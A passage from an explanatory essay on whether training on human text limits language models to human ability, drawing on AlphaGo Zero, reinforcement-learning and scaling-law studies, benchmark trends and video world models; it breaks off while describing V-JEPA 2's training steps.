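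Sutton added that a language model doesn't learn from surprise in normal use, because its parameters stay fixed. He also argued that the model has no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another. Patel answered that models can have the goal of solving mathematics problems, and that some had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computing, whereas it has to learn how the physical world responds. New theorems are therefore weaker evidence against his position than new findings in an experimental science would be.

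Patel suggested a compromise in which pretraining provides a starting point and reinforcement learning does the rest. The starting point matters because a program that never succeeds receives no reward to learn from. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a 1 in 10⁹⁴ chance of producing a specific 20-token answer. A base model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will succeed about ten times in 10,000, and training can build on those successes.

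Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle. But he said that in practice researchers have always become attached to that knowledge, and methods that rely on experience and computation have then overtaken them. DeepMind's programs for playing Go are the case he and Silver know best.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned partly from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

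AlphaGo Zero began with a network that played at random. For each position, the network gives every move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search program uses these outputs to explore 1,600 simulated continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. After the game, training adjusts the network to match the search program's move probabilities and to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

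AlphaGo Zero's loss for moves is the same cross-entropy that language models use, so it also learned by imitation. But it imitated a version of itself that had spent longer on each move. The examples it learned from therefore got better as it improved, unlike a body of human text.

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on. They also tested a larger self-taught network after 40 days of training.

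| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, yet the self-taught program beat the program built on the human-trained network within the first 24 hours of training. The last column fits Sutton's distinction, since the self-taught networks were worse at predicting people's moves but better at predicting what would happen, in this case who would win. The result about winners is less certain because, according to the article's text, the human-trained network predicted them better, which contradicts the article's table. The human-trained network had also learned from amateurs' games, and its training gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of the weight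 given to predicting moves.

These results show that a program can reach superhuman strength without human examples, and that predicting human moves well is a poor measure of strength. They don't show that learning from human examples makes a program weaker. AlphaGo Master, another version of AlphaGo, started from human games, continued with reinforcement learning and beat top professionals 60–0. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master also used features of the board that its designers had chosen by hand, so the human games may not be why it lost.

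Go suits this method unusually well. AlphaGo Zero was programmed with the rules, so it could compute the exact position after any sequence of moves. Every game ended within 722 moves, and a program could then determine the winner without error. AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of its own strength and completed about 19 games per second. A medical researcher, by contrast, may wait years for one result, can't simulate a patient exactly, and may have to decide whether a longer life is worth more pain.

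Silver and Sutton acknowledge this difficulty. They write that earlier reinforcement learning did not move from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many unclear ones. They answer that the world offers plenty of measurements, such as exam results, heart rate and the strength of a material, and that a system could combine them according to what a user wants. The user's satisfaction would then help to correct the combination. This might work for a user who wants to learn Spanish, because an exam comes soon and measures roughly the right thing. It is less clear what to measure in the early years of a new scientific theory.

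### What Silver and Sutton are building

Silver left DeepMind and became a director of a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*). By September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that could beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II.

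*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes its approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is meant to discover everything from the consequences of its own actions, "in a world built to teach it". These are plans, and the people describing them have money in the company. If the company succeeded, it would show that human text is unnecessary, but not that a model which starts from human text must stop at human level.

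Sutton has also founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton considers language models to be about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep correcting what it has learned. Their argument is a reason to doubt how far a system could get in an artificial world such as Ineffable's.

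Other researchers disagree with both men about language models. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some people at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think these models have a lot of potential.

### Can a model imitate learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has made a more precise argument in posts from 2025 and 2026. He separates imitative learning, in which a system learns to do what it has seen others do, from predictive learning, in which it forms an expectation about what will happen and corrects that expectation when something else happens. A person who moves to Glasgow soon learns to predict how the neighbours will pronounce a word, but may keep pronouncing it differently, because people choose their actions partly by what they want. A base model has no such separate choice, because its prediction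 of the next token is also what it writes.

Byrnes argues that imitation can copy what a learner does at one moment, but not the process by which the learner keeps changing. Suppose, for example, that a language model were given a record of AlphaGo Zero's games from the first day of its training, when its moves were nearly random, and had to predict its play on the third day. In between, training adjusted AlphaGo Zero's network 700,000 times, using 2,048 positions each time. The only known practical way to find out how the network would play after those roughly 1.4 billion positions is to do the training. The language model's parameters stay fixed while it writes, so it would somehow have to do equivalent work in its temporary internal activity.

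On this view, a model that imitates a scientist can write as the scientist writes today, but it can't become what the scientist would be after ten more years of work, because existing text doesn't show how the scientist would change. Larger pretraining runs wouldn't help much, since the model would learn to imitate more scientists as they were when they wrote.

The usual reply is that models also learn from the text in their context, without any change to their parameters. Patel gives the example of a model that tries one approach to a mathematics problem, identifies it as wrong and switches to another. Silver and Sutton also allow for this, saying in a footnote that a system may adapt to experience by any means, including changes in how it responds to feedback within its context.

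An experiment from 2022 suggests that a model can even learn this kind of adaptation by imitation. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the actions of programs that were learning simple tasks, using records of both their poor early attempts and their later successes. On a new task of the same kind, the transformer improved over repeated attempts, although its parameters no longer changed. But the tasks were small, and the relevant attempts fit in the transformer's context window.

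Byrnes's argument is stronger for learning over long periods. If a game of Go takes about 200 moves and each move is one token, a model that can read a million tokens at once could take in about 5,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played nearly a thousand times as many in its first three days. A person learning a profession also builds new concepts on earlier new ones, and it isn't clear how many levels of these concepts a model with fixed parameters can support.

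*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong post, points out, however, that continual learning can be a property of a whole system rather than of the model alone. A program could save a model's notes and show them to it later, or use its successful work as training data for the next version. Scientists also depend on notebooks and libraries. Notes may be enough for a result that takes a page to state, but much less useful for a skill that nobody can put into words. Training on successful work changes the parameters, but that is learning from outcomes, which Byrnes doesn't claim is limited in the same way.

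### What reinforcement learning adds

Most leading chatbots combine pretraining with reinforcement learning from outcomes. If reinforcement learning only made the base model's best answers more frequent, a limit set by human text might carry over to the finished system.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. Each model made many attempts at each problem, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. The versions trained by reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

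If a model gets a problem right with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the easier one 10% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 80% of the time and never solves the harder one. The table gives the expected share of the test solved.

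| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning made this invented model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but reduced the range of problems it could ever solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that something similar had happened to the real models. The base models could already produce the correct solutions, and training had made some solutions more likely at the expense of others.

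One objection is that a model given many attempts may guess the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Luck can't explain the whole result, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes all the tests. They also read some solutions to the hardest mathematics problems and found correct reasoning among them.

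Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were smallest on tasks that the original already did well. However, the original hadn't learned only from human text, because its developers had fine-tuned it on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model.

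The two studies can both be right, because they tested different models trained in different ways. Neither settles what happens in the largest commercial models, whose developers often don't release a base version for comparison.

Whether a base model can already produce an answer also depends on how many attempts it gets. At temperature 1, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce any proof. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10 billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raised its success on each step to 90%, it would complete the proof 35% of the time. Training would then have made the proof obtainable in practice, although one could also describe this as making an existing answer more frequent.

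AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could have played a brilliant game by chance. Reinforcement learning took it from random to superhuman play by repeatedly making good moves more likely, so making existing behavior more frequent can produce a new ability. Training adds a new ability when it reaches answers that the original model wouldn't have found in any practical number of attempts. This requires rewards along the way, because training can't strengthen a solution that never appears.

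### Discoveries in mathematics

Mathematics shares Go's main advantage, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton give as an early example of learning from experience, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated about 100 million more, with a program accepting or rejecting its steps. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result shows skill but not discovery, because the olympiad's problems already have solutions.

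On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in the formal language Lean. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the manuscripts.

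A Lean proof leaves little doubt that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, that nobody had proved it before and that it is interesting. If even a few of the manuscripts pass these tests, a system that starts from human text can do more than repeat what people have concluded.

The manuscripts would not show that pretraining alone enables a model to make discoveries if OpenAI also trained this model on outcomes, as it did its earlier reasoning models. A system may also make thousands of attempts and keep only the ones that pass a check. Silver and Sutton expect discoveries from systems of this kind, so the manuscripts would fit their view of learning from outcomes, even though Sutton thinks a language model is the wrong place to start.

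An older result shows that learning from outcomes isn't always necessary for discovery. In 2023, DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write short programs for the problem of finding large sets of points with no three in a line. A separate program scored each attempt and put the best ones into the next prompt, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, when the largest previously known had 496. The model supplied ideas that nobody had tried, but it needed the scoring program to identify which of its many attempts were good.

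A test of pretraining alone would remove that help. Researchers could give a base model unsolved problems, let it write without a length limit, and check only its single final answer. They would also need to know what its training data contained. Recent web text includes the output of models trained by reinforcement learning, and a new base model could learn their methods by imitation. Its success would then not show what can be learned from human writing alone.

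## What the claim predicts for models larger than GPT-4

If human text limits a model to human ability, larger pretraining runs should bring smaller and smaller gains as models approach that level. GPT-4 was near it on many exams, so runs 10 and 100 times as large should show whether this happens. But the scaling law predicts shrinking gains even without a limit, so a slowdown is evidence of one only if it is sharper than the law predicts and happens near human level.

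### The loss at 10 and 100 times GPT-4's computation

Training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so increasing both 10-fold takes 100 times as much computation. Under the original Chinchilla exponents, this cuts the model-size term of the loss to about 46% of its former value and the data term to about 52%. The exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated give 45% and 43%, and the fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* gives 44% for both.

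OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. A rough stand-in is a model trained with 10²⁵ operations at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which has about 290 billion parameters and trains on 5.8 trillion tokens. The table shows its reducible loss in nats per token, and the reducible loss with 10 and 100 times as much computation if parameters and tokens grow by equal factors.

| Fit | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
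|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.148 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.094 | 0.063 | 0.042 |

Under the last two fits, each 10-fold increase removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. The second increase therefore lowers the loss about two thirds as much as the first, even without a ceiling on ability.

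Under the re-estimate, the total loss falls only slightly over the 100-fold increase, from 1.91 to 1.86 nats. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the actual next token rises from 14.8% to 15.6%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%.

These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. No run in the original fit can have used much more than 5 × 10²² operations, and the last column is about 20,000 times that. The formula's predictions already got worse over the 50-fold gap in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*.

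### Why the loss curve can't reveal a ceiling on skill

The irreducible loss, E, measures how unpredictable text is, given what came before. A model that reached E would write exactly as people do, but that doesn't make E the human level. A record of fair coin tosses has an irreducible loss of one bit per toss, and a multiplication table has almost none, regardless of the ability of whoever wrote them down. People don't reach E when they predict text, since their estimated loss in the next-token game was higher than that of a small GPT-2.

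The scaling law has no special point at human level, and loss can keep falling smoothly after a particular skill has stopped improving. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain skill, and a larger model raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 90%. This lowers the loss on that token by 2.2 nats, but the average loss by only about 0.0002 nats. That is less than half a percent of the fall expected from 100 times as much computation, so nobody could tell from the curve whether the model had learned the skill.

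A flattening loss curve isn't evidence of a ceiling on ability either. As the loss approaches E, better prediction can lower it only slightly, but the skills needed for that last small reduction may be the ones that people find hard.

### What each version predicts

All five versions of the imitation ceiling are compatible with the same loss curve, but they predict different results on tests of ability as pretraining grows.

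| Version | Factual recall | Reasoning | Tasks where people are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective ceiling | Rises to the level of the people who write on each subject | Levels off at the writers' level | Levels off low, unless the text records outcomes |
| Information ceiling | Rises until the recorded facts run out | Levels off where the text doesn't determine the answer | Rises where records contain the pattern |
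| Output ceiling | Rises, but a single prompt draws out only part of it | Levels off in ordinary answers, but not after further training | Levels off in ordinary answers, but not after further training |
| Soft ceiling | Keeps rising | Slows near the best writers' level | Slows early, because the writers' level is low |
| Discovery ceiling | Keeps rising | Rises on problems that known methods can solve | Rises where known methods are enough |

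Factual recall is the least informative of the three, because under every version of the claim it should grow well beyond what any one person knows. In the tests of open-weight models, each 10-fold increase in parameters added about the same number of points. If that continues, a 100-fold increase in computation would add that number of points only once, because it would be split between 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as much text.

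The versions of the claim differ more clearly in what they predict about reasoning. If the objective ceiling holds and a model 10 times larger than GPT-4 already reasons like the best writers, a model 100 times larger than GPT-4 should reason no better at temperature 1. If the output ceiling holds, the larger model's ordinary answers would also be no better, but further training would bring out more ability in it than in the smaller model.

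People are weak at tasks such as predicting text, factoring numbers and noticing faint patterns in thousands of records. Even a ceiling set by the training objective allows a model to do what no person can on these tasks, as long as the text includes the outcome. Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors is an example of such text.

The soft ceiling may weaken as models grow, because once a model has learned the common patterns, rare abilities make up more of what is left to learn. The invented ability from earlier, which lowers the loss by 0.000007 nats per token, was less than 1/20,000 of Chinchilla's reducible loss, but it would be about 1/6,000 of the loss remaining at 10²⁷ operations. Each such ability would still lower the loss only slightly, though, and millions of obscure facts compete with it for the model's parameters.

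### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to connect loss with human ability, which became known as the Direct Approach. It converts a model's reducible loss into the length of text that a judge must read to tell the model from a person.

An ideal judge of whether a person or the model wrote a text knows how probable each token is in either case. A token with probability p if a person wrote the text and q if the model did multiplies the odds of a human writer by p/q. In human text, the logarithm of this ratio averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the model's reducible loss. If that loss is 0.1 nats per token, the judge gains an average of 0.1 nats of evidence from each token. Barnett and Besiroglu treat text written by the model in a similar way.

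The judge starts undecided and stops on reaching a chosen confidence, γ. The average number of tokens this takes is about

k ≈ s · (2γ − 1) · ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / (L − E)

Here L − E is the reducible loss, and the slowdown s is how many times more text a human judge needs than the ideal judge. To reach 90% confidence, the ideal judge needs about 1.76/(L − E) tokens. Under the re-estimated scaling law, that is about 19 tokens for the stand-in for GPT-4, 28 after a 10-fold increase in computation and 42 after a 100-fold increase. A human judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 930, 1,400 and 2,100 tokens in the same three cases.

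Even the largest of these models is therefore far from the perfect copy that the objective ceiling requires.

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model is at least as competent as an expert if a judge can't tell the model's writing from the expert's over a long enough text. For science, that might be the length of a paper. They combined estimates from colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and got very wide ranges. From the 15th to the 85th percentile, the slowdown ranged from about 10 to 289 and the required length from about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens.

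The middle values are a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens. With these values and 90% confidence, the original Chinchilla constants imply a training run of about 6 × 10³⁴ operations. Besiroglu, Barnett and two others re-estimated the constants the following year, and their values imply about 3 × 10³² operations, 200 times fewer but still tens of millions of times GPT-4's computation.

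Barnett and Besiroglu offer these numbers as an upper bound on what human-level ability will require, not a forecast, because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A Go program can beat every human player and still be easy to tell from one. Similarly, a language model that stopped making arithmetic mistakes would be more able but easier to tell from a person. The method can't show how far a model might exceed people, since it measures only how closely the model imitates them.

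Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the bound depends on a scaling law that may not hold so far beyond the data, and that their choice of length is largely a guess. They suggest measuring the slowdown by paying volunteers to identify the source of a text as it appears word by word. They also had to adjust their first distribution because it gave some probability to training runs already completed being large enough for transformative AI. Epoch AI later built an interactive forecasting model on the same method and warned that its outputs don't represent the authors' overall view.

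The assumption that indistinguishable text implies competence may also be wrong. A judge who reads a paper often can't tell invented measurements from real ones without repeating the experiment, so a model could write thousands of convincing papers and be unable to do the research. Human judges may also notice style sooner than errors, as raters did when they judged small imitations of ChatGPT to be nearly as good as the original. If so, the slowdown differs between style and errors. A long text could then pass even though its argument was wrong, which would make the supposed upper bound too low.

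### How much larger the later models were

Each whole-numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue this pattern, which implies about 10²⁵ for GPT-4. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-4.5 used only about 10 times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4.

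Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less computation than GPT-4.5's. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. Under the re-estimated law, tripling computation lowers the reducible loss by only about 18%.

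Epoch AI attributes this to cost. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, and the new methods for training reasoning models could match its overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI bases the 10-fold saving on limited data and says it varies between benchmarks. Even a much smaller saving would give developers a reason to spend more on post-training, whether or not pretraining was near a ceiling.

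Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, thinks GPT-4.5 also disappointed OpenAI. He told Transformer he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. That would show that better methods can outweigh a larger pretraining run, but the larger run could still have improved the model.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5, but there appear to be no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 to confirm this. Epoch AI's table has no figure even for GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

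### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one measure of how much models improved over this period. Epoch AI combines scores from nearly 40 benchmarks into the index, so that it can still compare models when the strongest ones score near the maximum on the older tests.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
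| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. This score is about 6 points above the earlier trend for reasoning models and close to the top of the range Epoch AI had predicted.

The index shows that AI systems kept improving after GPT-4, but not how they compare with people, because no point on its scale is marked as human level. A rise from 126 to 136 also isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160.

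Much of the rise came after developers introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while the best score among reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, so reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration.

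### Why the record cannot isolate pretraining

Between GPT-4 and the models of 2026, developers trained models on outcomes, let them write long chains of reasoning before answering, improved the training text and redesigned the networks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to combined investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The amount of pretraining is also hard to define. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it isn't clear whether the smaller model's total should include the computation that went into the larger one.

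DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as V3, changing only the post-training, and released it less than a month after V3. R1 scored 139.7 on the index and V3 scored 133.1. At the rate the non-reasoning models improved, a gain of 6.6 points would take more than a year.

OpenAI provided more direct evidence in late 2026, when it published its base models' log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, on text held back from training. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about the same as GPT-5.5's. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model's loss was lower still.

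GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher on the index than GPT-4, though their base models had similar losses. GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4.5, again with a similar loss. Most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 therefore seems to have come from work done after pretraining. But equal losses don't guarantee equally able base models. One of DeepSeek's 2026 base models had a lower loss than a larger one but was worse at competition mathematics.

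The loss figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and the graph would understate progress around that time. OpenAI also admits that it used little held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, which the article considers unlikely but possible.

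If the figures are roughly right, the years from 2023 to 2025 were a poor test of the imitation ceiling. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's released models had barely improved at predicting text, so their gains and failures show little about what better prediction can do. The fall in prediction loss from GPT-5.3 onwards is a better test, but OpenAI also improved its post-training over that period.

Slower gains from pretraining could also come from a shortage of good new text, benchmarks that leave little room for improvement, or developers' preference for models that are cheap to run.

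### A comparison that could separate the explanations

A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training base models of several sizes with the same design and mixture of text. Researchers would test each model, give them all the same further training, and test them again. The tasks would need to include some where the best writers' level is known and models could score well above it.

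If the base models levelled off at the writers' level but the further-trained ones kept improving with size, the output ceiling would be the best explanation. If both levelled off there while performance on other tasks kept rising, the objective or information ceiling would be more likely. The soft ceiling predicts a more gradual levelling off. If gains shrank at the same rate above and below human level, the scaling law would be enough to explain them. The training text would also have to exclude the output of models trained on outcomes, so that the base models learned only from human writing.

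Meta's Llama 3 family comes fairly close to such a series. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight of these models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining computation. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods had little time to improve. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted for a model trained with 10 times GPT-4's computation.

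Results on the index are similar. Llama 3.1 scored 115.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. If all three models were trained on the same amount of text, their scores rose by about 8 points for each 10-fold increase in computation, compared with 11 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI also had two years to improve its other methods, so the extra computation may account for only part of those 11 points.

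The re-estimated scaling law predicts most of the slowdown in gains within the Llama 3.1 family, so the slowdown is weak evidence of an approaching ceiling. The gain in index score shrank from about 10 points over the first increase in model size to 3.5 over the second, while the predicted reduction in loss shrank from 0.092 nats to 0.037. The scores are also uncertain by several points, and they were measured only after Meta had post-trained the models.

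*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested models before and after further training, but the models were very small, and the study was not designed to compare them with the people who wrote their training text. Chess would allow that comparison because ratings put players and models on the same scale, but the ChessFormer experiments used only one network size.

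## Video and sensory recordings as training data

A camera records events whether or not anyone understands them. Footage of a glass falling off a table shows how it breaks, including details that the person filming never noticed. A model that predicted such footage perfectly would reproduce the behaviour of glass rather than a writer's skill at describing it, so models trained on recordings seem to avoid being limited to human ability. Yann LeCun, now executive chairman of AMI Labs, argues that text is too scarce and contains too little information to teach a machine how the world works, but that video could.

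### Counting a child's bytes

LeCun supports this by comparing a small child with a language model. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces an early version of the comparison. A large model trains on 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, while a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has a million nerve fibres per eye, which each carry 10 bytes per second. In a later version, the text comes to 10¹⁴ bytes (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*) and the optic nerve carries about a megabyte per second (Economist Writing Every Day, *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*).

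| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Rate for the child's eyes | 20 million bytes per second | 1 million bytes per second |
| Child's total after 16,000 hours | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's total divided by text | 58 | 0.6 |

LeCun rounded the first ratio to 50 and treats the second as roughly equal. The later figure for text is more realistic, because 2 bytes is about enough to store a token's number in the vocabulary, while the letters of an average English token take about 4. The figure for the eyes is less certain, since some estimates for the optic nerve are as low as 1 megabit per second. At that rate, the child would receive only about 7 × 10¹² bytes, a fourteenth of the text.

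The later version puts more weight on time, comparing the child's four years with the 400,000 years a person would need to read the text. But human reading speed doesn't limit a language model. Children also act on the world as they watch it. In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun himself describes eight-month-olds who keep throwing toys from a highchair to watch them fall. Children who have been blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any of this visual data.

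### What a byte of video is worth

Eight seconds of uncompressed video at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second takes up about 530 million bytes, as much as the text of almost 900 novels. But a model gains little from many of these bytes. Much of the video is repetition, because each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. Other bytes record noise in the camera's sensor or the exact position of every leaf on a tree, which are as unpredictable as coin tosses.

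According to Le's notes, LeCun replies that self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict one part of the data from another, as in pretraining, needs redundancy. He is right that a model can't learn anything from data whose parts are unrelated. But a hundred hours of film of a blank wall are extremely redundant and teach a model almost nothing after the first second. The value of a recording depends on how many regularities it contains that the model hasn't already learned, and a byte count doesn't measure that.

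Language is a dense summary of what people have already observed. The sentence "High water comes about 50 minutes later each day" sums up weeks of watching a harbour and leaves out the irrelevant details. Short training clips, such as the 16-second ones that one leading video model uses, are too short to show the tide turning. But the sentence includes only what the observer noticed. Footage of the harbour might also show how the swell changes before a storm, even if nobody ever wrote about it.

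Bill Peebles, who leads OpenAI's work on its video generator Sora, accepts that video contains much less "intelligence per bit" than text. But he argues in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that there is so much more video than text that it contains more intelligence in total.

### Levine's explanation

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Sergey Levine, a researcher at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, asks why predicting text has produced general abilities when predicting video has not. He proposes that language models copy the results of human learning instead of learning about the world in roughly the way people do. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". The prisoners in Plato's cave see only shadows of real objects, and on this view a language model sees only shadows of human thought. A video model doesn't have the results of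 human learning to copy, so it has to develop its own way of understanding what it sees.

Levine gave Patel the example of a camera outside a building that films clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could keep learning about the ice particles in the clouds indefinitely and never learn about the pedestrians. With text, people have already selected what they think matters.

LeCun has another explanation for the same failure. A vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every possible next word a probability, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame. If he is right, a better way of predicting video should produce general abilities without text, whereas if Levine is right, the improved model might see and plan movements well but still have to rediscover the reasoning that language models copy. Comparing video models with language models would also require tasks that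 don't favour text, since most tests of general ability are written.

Levine's account resembles Byrnes's argument that imitation can't copy the process by which people keep learning. But Levine's account doesn't show that a language model must stay within human knowledge, because the model copies many people at once and can combine what they knew.

### Predicting pixels

The most direct way to train on video is to predict the pixels. Suppose a ball rolls towards a fork and goes left or right equally often. Let a pixel on the left path be 1 if the ball is there and 0 if not, and let q be the network's prediction. If the loss is the squared error, its expected value is

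½(1 − q)² + ½q²

This is lowest at q = ½, so the best single prediction shows a half-visible ball on each path. The Next Web calls the result a blurry average.

Developers have tried to avoid the blur by cutting frames into small squares, turning the squares into tokens and predicting them as a language model predicts words. LeCun says this doesn't work very well. Sora uses diffusion instead. During training, a program adds random noise to a video, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Different starting noise gives different videos, so the ball can go clearly left in one and clearly right in another. The program can therefore produce possible futures without listing the probability of each.

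Sora divides a video into small blocks of space and time and processes them all together. Peebles, one of its developers, says this helps objects persist through a scene. He also says that when a simulated basketball player misses a shot in Sora 2, the ball usually bounces off the backboard instead of drifting into the hoop. He is describing his own product, but the example is a reasonable sign of progress because the prompt asked for a successful shot.

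Generating video frame by frame is harder because errors build up, as they do in other kinds of imitation. According to MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, the frames can quickly turn into something that looks like noise. Vincent Sitzmann's group at MIT developed a method, Diffusion Forcing, to keep the frames stable. An unaffiliated start-up built on it to make a version of Minecraft in which a model generates every frame.

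### Predicting abstract representations

LeCun would rather have a model predict an abstract description of the video that leaves out whatever it can't predict. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas without tracking a single molecule. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the idea at Meta, with LeCun as a co-author. They trained their model in five steps:

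1. A program cuts a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, then hides some of the blocks.
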